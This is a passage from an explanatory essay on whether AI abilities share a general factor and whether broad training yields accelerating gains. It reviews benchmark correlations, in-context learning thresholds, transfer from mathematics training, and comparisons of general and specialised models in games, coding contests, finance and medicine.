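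The correlations among real models' abilities could easily have arisen in this way, because larger models usually get more training on everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general-factor score and its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, which corresponds to about 29% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives 25% for the curved relationship they fitted. Size therefore explains part of the factor, and the rest could come from the quantity and quality of training data, which their analysis did not measure. The curve rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and gently beyond 30 billion, so gains diminish when scores are plotted against the plain number of parameters.

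Time is another possible common cause, since later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After he removed the trend, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, and every correlation remained positive. So progress over time doesn't fully explain the factor. But removing the trend doesn't correct for differences in budget, which can be enormous even between models released in the same month.

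Krakauer also removed the general component and found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. He sees this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. The average is weak evidence, however, because five equally correlated tests would give exactly −0.25 after the same subtraction, even if no ability came at the expense of another. The individual correlations are more informative. The remaining correlation was +0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate science, and −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate science. Relative to their overall level, models that were strong in graduate science tended to be weak in school arithmetic.

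Instruction tuning, which trains a finished language model to follow requests, is the closest thing to an intervention in these studies. Burnell and colleagues found that it was correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). The largest GPT-3 model had a reasoning score of −0.02, and its most advanced instruction-tuned relative had 3.58, on a scale where one unit is about one standard deviation. Among the smallest models in the family, reasoning hardly differed between the two versions, but the language modelling score was −0.51 without tuning and −4.00 with it. The versions may have differed in other ways too, but these results suggest that a developer can change one ability without a matching change in another, even when the two are positively correlated across models.

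Psychologists face the same uncertainty about people. Krakauer points out that the general factor is well established as a statistical regularity but not as a cause. Spearman proposed "mental energy" as the cause. According to Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, tests correlate because each draws on many small processes, some of which other tests also use. According to a third account, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another develop.

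These accounts have different implications for convexity. A single underlying capacity gives the steady gain of 2.7 standard deviations per step in the earlier example. Overlapping processes give gains in proportion to the overlap. Mutualism can make the gains grow. Suppose each ability would reach level 1 on its own and also gains a tenth of the level of every other ability. With n abilities, the level q of each satisfies q = 1 + 0.1(n − 1)q. The combined level of one, three, five and seven abilities is then 1, 3.75, 8.3 and 17.5, so each new pair of abilities adds more than the last. At eleven abilities the equation has no solution, so the effect would have to weaken before then.

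All three accounts predict positive correlations, so distinguishing between them takes evidence beyond a correlation table, such as experiments that train a model on some tasks and test it on others.

### One scale or many

Even if abilities did help one another, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel would object that intelligence has no single correct measure. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they adopt a definition of intelligence close to Legg and Hutter's, but argue that there is no correct way to sort all possible goals and environments into types or to decide how much each type should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, but another formula would be about as plausible and give a very different answer.

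Vision is one of their examples. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes complex processing, but it's unclear why it should be measured on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human cognition, and including it means giving it an arbitrary weight. They also reject human performance as a neutral standard, because it favours tasks that people happen to do well over ones they cannot do, such as sensing electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

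Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which far exceed humans at some tasks and fall far below them at others. Schneider counts current chatbots as savant systems. She argues that a machine could become superintelligent without first having ordinary human-like ability, and that people who wait for that stage may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a well-defined peak. They think savant-like systems are much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. That prediction depends on how long the unevenness of AI abilities (often called jaggedness) lasts.

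One reply is that a summary number can be arbitrary and still predict well. Developers and researchers already use such numbers, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", so how much it loses is partly an empirical question.

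The more strongly tests correlate with each other, the less a ranking depends on which tests are chosen. Suppose two researchers each choose five tests, with none in common, and rank systems by their average score. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, the two averages correlate at 5r / (1 + 4r). Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.73 for language models, which gives 0.93, so the choice of tests makes little difference to the ranking. With the 0.106 from the video-game competition, the averages correlate at only 0.37, and the researchers would often disagree about which program was better. Krakauer notes that in people, general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and the factor predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

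This answers the objection of arbitrariness for language models on text-based exams, but the correlations across a much wider range of tasks are unknown. A broad average also can't reveal a weakness that few of its tests measure. Burnell and colleagues suggest that factor scores could predict performance on a new task if one knows which abilities the task requires, but this is hard to know for unfamiliar work. *One Capability or Many?* reports that structural and predictive tests disagree about benchmarks of economically valuable work, so researchers who find a dominant factor still need to check its predictions.

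Good predictions also wouldn't show whether the gains are convex, because two indices can rank systems in the same order and still give curves of different shapes.

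## What happens when one system is trained on many tasks

Training experiments can show whether learning one task improves or worsens performance on another, which correlations between test scores cannot. Researchers call an improvement "transfer" and a decline "interference".

### How tasks help and hinder one another

Joint training can help because tasks share structure. A network needs to detect edges in photographs of both cats and cars, so training on either set helps with the other. Suppose several tasks depend on one shared quantity, and each task supplies 100 noisy examples for estimating it. Pooling the examples helps every task, but each additional task helps less than the one before, because the expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of examples. A second task removes 50% of the original error, a third removes 17% and a fourth 8%.

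Shared structure can also speed up later learning. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a model in which a network first learns what its tasks have in common and then learns their distinct parts much more quickly. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) derives a similar reduction in the number of examples a new task requires. At the standard rate for learning one task from scratch, halving the error on a moderately smooth function of eight inputs takes 32 times as many examples. Earlier training on many related tasks can take the place of many of those examples. This is close to what the convexity premise requires, because old skills make new ones easier to learn. But a network learns the common structure only once, and it isn't obvious why the fiftieth task should gain more from it than the tenth.

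Interference arises when tasks need different values of the same parameter. Suppose task A works best with a value of 3 and task B with a value of 5. Training on A pushes the parameter down and training on B pushes it up, so it settles near 4, which is not ideal for either task. A larger network has room to handle the two tasks separately. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of tasks a simple image classifier could fit grew in proportion to its size when it had to store every task in its parameters.

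In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Gato, an early attempt at a very broad system. A single network played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It showed that one set of parameters could handle hundreds of tasks, but not that each task benefited from training on the others. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. A network trained on the pool outperformed the laboratories' existing methods on robots that had little data of their own. For robots with plenty of data, only a much larger network benefited from the pool.

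### Mixing text, speech and images

That pattern, in which size turns interference into transfer, has a formula. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran over 250 experiments on seven types of data, including text, speech, images, computer code and molecules written as strings of symbols. They first trained networks on one type at a time and then on seven of the possible pairs, with half of the data from each type. They measured loss, the error in predicting the next piece of data, and fitted this formula to the pairs:

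joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D the total amount of training data.
- C is the most that the two types of data can help each other.
- A/N^α and B/D^β are the costs of competition. They shrink as the network and the data grow. A, B, α and β are constants that differ from pair to pair.

Once C exceeds the sum of the two penalties, one network trained on both types predicts better than two networks of the same size trained separately. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where C equals that sum the competition barrier. For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute with about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens (the small units that make up the data). They then trained a network with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier as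 predicted. This is good evidence for the formula, but only for one pair of data types.

The formula describes diminishing returns throughout, even though crossing the barrier may look like a breakthrough. Suppose a pair has C = 0.1 and a competition penalty of 0.4 at 1 billion parameters, which halves each time the network becomes four times as large (ignoring the data term for simplicity). At 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 billion parameters, the net benefit of joint training is −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.05 and 0.075. It turns positive above 16 billion, but each gain is half the previous one, and the benefit can never exceed 0.1.

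A 2.7-billion-parameter network trained on speech and text made almost no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps. Such pauses became rarer in larger networks, which presumably had room to improve on both types of data at once. Aghajanyan and colleagues cite similar findings for languages. Conneau and colleagues (2019) described a "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages made a model worse, and later work found that the effect was weaker in larger models.

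None of this shows whether a third or a tenth type of data would help more than the second. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) partly addresses this by measuring interference among three types at once. Its formula also lets transfer differ by direction, so speech could help with text more than text helps with speech. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that several earlier studies of images and text added plain text to a set of captioned images. This changed both the mixture and the total amount of data, so their results can't isolate the effect of the mixture.

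### When a network stops memorising its tasks

The closest experimental test of a nonlinear gain from breadth comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, where researchers can vary the number of tasks and keep everything else the same. These experiments study in-context learning, a network's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. People use this ability when they show a chatbot three labelled invoices and ask it to label a fourth.

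*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The network sees eight numbers and has to predict their weighted sum, to which the experimenters add random noise. It then sees the answer and moves on to the next eight numbers, for up to 16 rounds with the same weights. In the main comparison, every network trained on 128 million sequences of these rounds, and only the number of different weight lists varied.

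There are two good strategies. A network can memorise the lists from training and work out which one best fits the current examples. Or it can calculate the weights from the examples using what statisticians call ridge regression, which also works for lists that weren't in training. Suppose each task has two weights, and training included only the lists (2, 1) and (−1, 3). If a new task has the weights (1, 2), the correct answer for the inputs 2 and 1 is 4. The memorising strategy picks (2, 1), the nearest stored list, and answers 5 however many examples it is given, while ridge regression gets closer to 4 with each example.

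With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones, as the memorising strategy would. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained the networks on more sequences without adding any tasks. This made predictions less like ridge regression up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like it beyond that. Above the threshold, then, more training on the same tasks improved performance on new ones. A network trained on 32,768 tasks encountered each about 3,900 times, so it had ample opportunity to memorise them.

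The threshold is therefore the number of tasks at which the effect of further training reverses. With a fixed amount of training, performance on new tasks improved smoothly as tasks were added, with no jump at the threshold. Raventós and colleagues infer that the change would become abrupt only with an unlimited number of sequences per task.

Kirsch and colleagues found a similar transition with images. They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels according to a random formula and shuffled the ten labels, so every "7" might be labelled "2". The transformer saw a series of labelled images and had to label the next one.

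As the number of training tasks rose, the networks went through three phases. At first they memorised each task and gained nothing from the examples in the input. Then they used the examples to identify which training task they were facing. Finally they learned how to do the task from the examples, so they could handle new tasks. The last phase needed at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network.

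The resulting skill carried over to other collections of images, but unevenly. After training only on digits, the network saw 99 labelled examples of a new task and labelled the hundredth. It was right 74% of the time on digits, 62% on pictures of clothing and 19% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where guessing would give 10%. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network that already recognised photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%. Training on thousands of scrambled tasks had taught the first network a general method of learning, but the knowledge of photographs had to come from the second.

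### A race, then a shortage of space

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains why a threshold exists. Its tasks are sequences of ten symbols in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. A network can either memorise the probabilities for every task or estimate them from the sequence it is given. The researchers found two thresholds.

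The first threshold, at about 94 tasks, depends on whether generalising or memorising becomes useful to the network first. The general part of the network, which estimates probabilities, takes the same time to form however many tasks there are, but memorising takes longer with more tasks. Whichever becomes useful first receives most of the later training. Near 94 tasks, networks that differed only in their random starting values either learned the general method quickly or never learned it. To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed down the general part, which roughly doubled the threshold. Making memorisation easier raised it about tenfold.

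The second threshold, at about 7,000 tasks, probably reflects the network's limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, a network learns the general method, then switches to memorising because that eventually fits the training tasks better. Above 7,000 tasks, by the paper's estimate, this network can't store the tasks well enough for memorising to fit them better than the general method does.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports the same temporary generalisation in three other settings. It explains this as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training data and how complex the strategy is. Memorising fits better but becomes more complex with every added task, so the more tasks there are, the longer a network must train before the better fit outweighs the complexity. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026)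 derives a similar sequence mathematically for artificial documents that mix several topics.

| Study | Task | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | Scrambled images | At least 8,192 tasks | The network learns unfamiliar tasks |
| Raventós and colleagues, smaller network | Weighted sums | 2,048 to 4,096 | More practice helps on unfamiliar tasks |
| Raventós and colleagues, larger network | Weighted sums | 16,384 to 32,768 | More practice helps on unfamiliar tasks |
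| Gibson and colleagues | Symbol sequences | About 94 | General method appears, then fades |
| Gibson and colleagues | Symbol sequences | About 7,000 | General method lasts |

### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends on the tasks, the network and how the network is trained. When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of weights per task from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold rose from roughly 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and then 66,000. This growth is slow compared with that of the range of possible tasks, which expands exponentially with the number of weights. Making a small network deeper or wider also raised the threshold, presumably because the network could memorise more, but widening the larger network had no effect. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps parameters small, lowered the threshold but also made performance worse.

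The threshold also depends on how different the tasks are. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), Goddard and colleagues varied how widely the training tasks spread in direction and found a threshold at roughly 120°, or about 135° with noisier answers. A network may therefore gain less from ten thousand nearly identical tasks than from a few hundred very different ones.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the transition exactly for a simplified transformer with a very large number of inputs. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) places it where the number of tasks equals the number of inputs, and finds that it doesn't depend on the test tasks. With eight inputs, the threshold would be eight tasks, about 1/2,000 of the lowest figure for Raventós and colleagues'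 larger network. The theory isn't meant for so few inputs, but the gap shows how poorly a threshold measured in one kind of network predicts the threshold in another.

Training on more tasks can also give worse results if training time is limited. Kirsch and colleagues' networks often made almost no progress for tens of thousands of steps before suddenly improving, and the delay grew with the number of tasks. Networks trained on too many tasks were still stuck after 50,000 steps. Larger training batches shortened the delay, and using a single task for part of every batch removed it.

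### Do these curves support convexity?

As a system is trained on more tasks, its performance on new tasks improves at an accelerating rate over only part of the range. In the experiment with weighted sums, a network that matches ridge regression can't improve further on new tasks, because no other method does better on average. A curve that starts flat, rises and then levels off is convex at first and concave later.

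Researchers usually plot these results with equal distances for each doubling of the number of tasks. If each of the nine doublings from 64 tasks to 32,768 brought the same improvement, the plot would show a steady rise, but the gain per task would shrink rapidly from the start. The first doubling would add 64 tasks and the last would add 16,384.

The time that a general method lasts before memorising replaces it does grow faster than the number of tasks, as Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and confirmed. By Gibson and colleagues' fitted formula, the method lasts about four times as long with 5,250 tasks as with 3,500. This convex effect of breadth makes the skill last longer during training but does not make it better.

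### The same effect in real data

Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran a comparable experiment with real tables. Their network takes some complete rows of a table as input and fills in a missing value in other rows. Each task uses one column as the target and some of the others as clues. They varied the number of tasks from 5 to tens of thousands without changing the table. As the number of tasks grew, performance on unrelated tables rose from barely better than guessing to good, and they report no sharp threshold.

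A network that was trained only on handwritten digits, stored as a table of pixel values, could predict Californian house prices from examples. The usefulness of a training table depended mostly on its number of columns, and tables from the same field as the test table were no more useful than others. Removing about 70% of the columns from a table of college data reduced the network to the level of a simple linear model, while removing the same share of rows did much less harm.

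A table with k columns yields about k × 2^(k−1) tasks, or roughly 5,000 for 10 columns and 10 million for 20. The same results could therefore easily show accelerating gains if breadth is measured in columns and diminishing gains if it is measured in tasks.

Shaheen and colleagues think the networks learn one general procedure, which is to find similar rows among the examples and combine their values. If so, the benefit of breadth should level off once a network has mastered that procedure. The results for pairs of tables fit this. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network trained on the college table scored 0.918, and adding a second, weaker table raised the score to 0.919. In a collection of 1,732 tables, keeping only the 607 with at least 30 columns made results worse, so variety helped even when some of the tables were poor training material by themselves.

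### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

Large language models offer a different way to test whether skill transfers between tasks. After the initial training on text, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. They prefer mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. If skill in these subjects transfers to others, training on a narrow set of problems could improve a model broadly.

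In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 existing models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved in mathematics failed to carry the gains to other fields. They then trained two versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One version learned by reinforcement, and the other learned to copy correct solutions written by a larger model. Each column of the table gives the average score, in per cent, on four tests.

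| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks with little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Copied solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Training a model to copy solutions and training it with reinforcement learning both raised mathematics scores by more than 20 points. Copying solutions also cut the score on the group of tests that includes conversation and following instructions by more than half, whereas reinforcement learning raised it. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less, which may be why it did less damage to existing skills.

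Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which every trained version scored between 65% and 69%, up from the original model's 10.7%. Such a large jump after every kind of training suggests that the original model's score understated its ability, perhaps because it didn't answer in the expected form. Without that test, the gain was 9.5 points from reinforcement learning and less than 1 from copying.

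*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six fields, with 3,000 problems from each. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another field. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables only when trained on problems of the same kind. The pattern was similar in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues note that the first three fields are common in the text the models originally learned from, and suggest that practice in other fields brings out skills a model already has, while an unfamiliar skill needs direct training. They also found that selecting problems by difficulty improved results within a field but harmed transfer to others.

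This counts against the idea that broader training automatically produces abilities nobody trained. It doesn't show how capability grows with each added field, because Cheng and colleagues compared single fields with a mixture of all six rather than adding fields one at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) adds that studies of this kind, including both of these, gave the models no tools, such as a way to run code. Models that learn to use a tool in one field might transfer more of what they learn to other fields, since the same tool is useful in many.

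### From toy tasks to frontier models

To apply the threshold results to the largest models, researchers would first need a way to count tasks. Two weight lists are either the same or different, but nobody can say whether sorting invoices and sorting receipts are one task or two. Researchers would also need to know how well the best possible method could do. In the weighted-sum experiment, they could tell memorising from calculating because they knew exactly what each would predict, but no such standard exists for writing a legal brief.

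They would also need to know how the threshold grows with the number of weights. Between 8 and 32 weights, it rose roughly in proportion. If that continued to 8,000 weights, the threshold would be around 16 million tasks, but 8,000 is 250 times the largest number that Raventós and colleagues tested. The threshold could be lower for language tasks because they share far more structure than random weight lists, or higher because larger models can memorise more.

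In most of these experiments, the unfamiliar tasks come from the same family as the training tasks. The drop from 74% on digits to 19% on photographs that Kirsch and colleagues found suggests that a network can be well past the threshold for one family and still do poorly on another.

The convexity premise would also need more than one threshold, since each of these gains levels off. Gibson and colleagues expect a series of transitions in deeper networks with more complicated data, as the networks learn longer and longer patterns. If those transitions brought equal gains at equal intervals, growth would be linear overall. For convex growth, later transitions would have to bring larger gains or come closer together. These experiments can't show whether they do, because they mostly study one or two transitions in small networks.

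## General systems against specialised ones

The experiments on joint training mostly used small networks under controlled conditions. Comparing full-sized systems is a cruder test of the same idea. If generality makes a system more capable, a general system should be able to beat a specialised one at the specialised system's own task. Researchers have made many such comparisons, but few are fair, because the general system has usually also had much more computing power.

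### General methods and general systems

DeepMind's game-playing programs are a popular example of general systems outperforming specialised ones. Over the series, the developers built in progressively less knowledge, and the programs got stronger.

| Program | What the developers supplied | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, human expert games, some hand-made features | Go | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
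| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules | Go | Beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | Go, chess, shogi | Won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero (2019) | No human games, and no rules to look ahead with | The same three and 57 Atari games | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly better at Go |

DeepMind used almost the same learning procedure for all three of AlphaZero's games, so the method was general, but the resulting systems were narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go at all. It also trained a separate MuZero network for each game, including each Atari game. These systems are good evidence for letting programs learn instead of building in human knowledge, but they can't show that learning Go makes a network better at chess.

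Computing power matters here too, since DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. In chess, specialised engineering later regained the lead. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the program's chess-specific search, which AlphaZero had beaten. Stockfish has since won most of the major computer chess championships, usually ahead of an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method.

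### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialised language model with a more general successor. The specialist, o1-ioi, was the general model o1 with extra training on programming problems. OpenAI built it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, and engineers designed its strategy by hand. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, and the system ran them on test inputs that the model had also written. The system then grouped programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

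On the contest website Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised it to 1807, and adding the full hand-made strategy raised it to 2214. The general model o3 reached 2724 without any of that strategy. At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. On the same problems, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 developed its own checking method, often writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of the fast program it would submit.

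o1-ioi and o3 did not use equal compute. OpenAI gave o3 much more reinforcement learning than o1, though o3 drew only about 1,000 samples per problem at the IOI. o1-ioi also competed live, whereas OpenAI tested o3 afterwards. Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and o3, the next general model, scored another 510 points higher. Nobody reported how a specialised o3 would have done.

Specialised systems led again at the IOI two years later. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe training Nvidia's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra further on programming problems and entering it unofficially in the 2026 contest. The system submitted ten programs per problem in each of five rounds, using the scores from one round to guide the next. It scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human,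 but it used up to 760 top-end graphics processors, which no contestant had.

But the specialist's training examples came from GLM-5.2, a general model that still scored higher on a single attempt at the 2025 problems (66.0% against 59.4%). Ficek and colleagues didn't report GLM-5.2's score with the same five rounds of correction, so it's unclear how much of the specialist's win came from specialised training.

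### Finance

Bloomberg, a financial-data company, trained BloombergGPT on a mixture of financial and general text. The model was an early test of whether a profession needs its own language model. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* and found that GPT-4 did better on most tasks. On one set of questions about company accounts, GPT-4 got 76% right, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain the difference.

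GPT-4 scored 56.7 at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements, while BloombergGPT scored 60.8 and a simple statistical model trained on similar agreements scored 82.7. The same kind of model scored only 17.2 when trained on general text. Very narrow training can evidently work extremely well, as long as the task is close to the training data.

Later financial models had mixed results. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, asked models to find errors in Chinese financial documents. Two financial models built on the same general model scored 15.8 and 3.2, while the general model itself scored 9.9. GPT-4o scored 48.3, perhaps with an unfair advantage because He and colleagues had used it to generate the errors, but Qwen3-14B, another general model, scored 43.2 without that advantage. Training Qwen3-14B on error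 detection improved its score by 10.7%. Training on the task itself seems to help more reliably than general training in finance.

### Medicine

The comparison is cleaner in medicine, because Google has a general model and a medical version of the same size. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) built MedGemma by training the general model Gemma 3 further on medical text and images. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. The scores are percentages, except in the chest X-ray row, which gives F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed findings and false alarms.

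| Test | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 86.2 | 74.9 | 93.9 |
| Harder expert questions (MedXpertQA) | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 |
| Skin photographs | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Retina photographs | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |

MedGemma outperformed the general model of the same size in every comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger general model, did better than MedGemma on text and skin photographs but much worse on tissue slides and retinas. Part of that gap is probably because MedGemma's training included other images from the same skin, tissue and retina collections. The chest X-rays came from a source not used in its training, and there its lead over Gemini was 13 points instead of 48. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer general models may have narrowed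 these gaps.

Much of the specialised models' advantage in text may come from recalling knowledge learned in training. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of medical reviews. MedGemma did significantly better than Gemma when both relied on what they had learned in training, but not when both were given the underlying studies. The advantage also depends on the task. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma outscored nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but it scored 81.7% on treatment plans, compared with 96.2% for the general model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

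Specialised training can also make a model worse in its own specialty. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter model understood medical jargon less well than the original and was more overconfident about it. Comparisons across model families are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that several general models did at least as well as most medical ones, but it warns that the models also differed in generation and scale.

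### Mathematics

In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two purpose-built systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad. After people translated the problems into a formal language, the systems earned 28 of 42 points, taking up to three days on one problem. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. The problems were different, and Google had given its model extra training on mathematics, so the improvement can't be credited to generality alone.

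### Where specialists keep their lead

AlphaFold is the standard counterexample. DeepMind designed it specifically to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and no chatbot appears to have replaced it. A general system can run AlphaFold as a tool. Weather forecasting is similar, because the best neural networks for it learn from decades of gridded measurements, and the text used to train language models contains little of that data.

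Breadth has helped even specialised systems, within limits. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, as well as proteins. DeepMind reported that it predicted how proteins bind to these molecules more accurately than tools made for each kind of binding.

Specialised models are also much cheaper to run. Sellergren and colleagues estimate that computing costs were 500 times lower for the smallest MedGemma than for the most expensive model they compared it with. Ficek and colleagues trained a small programming model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time. On the 2025 IOI problems it scored 48.5% on a single attempt, slightly more than the 45.5% of the untuned Nemotron-3-Ultra, which uses 55 billion. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters sorted patients' requests better than two larger language models,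 one of them with 7 billion. Only the small model had trained on the hospital's own data, which makes this an uneven test of ability, but a hospital choosing software would face the same choice.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people argue that, in principle, a general system can't outperform specialised ones. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for methods that learn from examples.

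For example, one rule for predicting rain is that tomorrow will be like today, and another is that it will be the opposite. Three days can form eight sequences of wet and dry. If all eight are equally likely, each rule is right about the third day in four of them, and no cleverer rule could do better on average.

In most real places, wet days tend to come together, so the first rule does better. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible pattern, and nearly all of them are indistinguishable from noise. But in real tasks, nearby points tend to have similar values and the same causes tend to have the same effects, and a general system can exploit this shared structure across a huge range of tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure already reflects a similar assumption, because it gives simple environments more weight.

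The no-free-lunch theorem applies to specialised systems as well as general ones. AlphaFold would do no better than guessing if its performance were averaged over every conceivable relation between protein sequences and shapes. The theorem rules out a system that beats all others at every conceivable task, but it doesn't exclude one that exceeds humans at every human ability, which is a much weaker requirement.

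### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use this theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but most of their case doesn't depend on it. Like Chollet, they deny that humans are general in any absolute sense. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and that people seem general to themselves only because they don't notice the tasks they are hopeless at.

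Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He believes a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time and memory are always limited, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They seem to be right about the limits, but this doesn't count against machines overtaking people, because it means a system has less to master before it exceeds humans at everything they can do.

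Proponents of specialised systems mainly argue that a system with fixed resources has less for each task as it takes on more of them, so a specialist should perform better. They say an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to match a protein specialist at predicting structures.

How a general system compares with specialised ones depends on how much their tasks have in common. Suppose ten tasks each need 100 units of training, 80 of which cover skills that all ten share. With a budget of 100 units, a specialist can master one task. A general system with the same budget can spend 80 units on the shared skills and 2 on each task, so it masters none of them. But it needs only 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 units to master all ten, whereas ten specialists need 1,000. The specialist is therefore better at its task when budgets are equal, but the general system wins if serving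 ten markets lets its developer raise more money.

This fits the medical results fairly well. MedGemma beat a general model of its own size, but a much larger general model beat MedGemma on medical text. Medical text probably has a lot in common with other subjects, more than retina photographs do.

It also suggests that, when resources are fixed, extra breadth reduces specialised performance, which is a difficulty for the convexity premise. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) measured the reverse effect, the loss of general ability from specialising, in a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary training on finance raised the model's finance score from 34.2 to 61.5 and lowered its average on general tests from 57.8 to 50.4. A gentler method reached 59.5 in finance and kept the general average at 55.2. Both methods involved a trade-off, but its size depended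 heavily on the training method.

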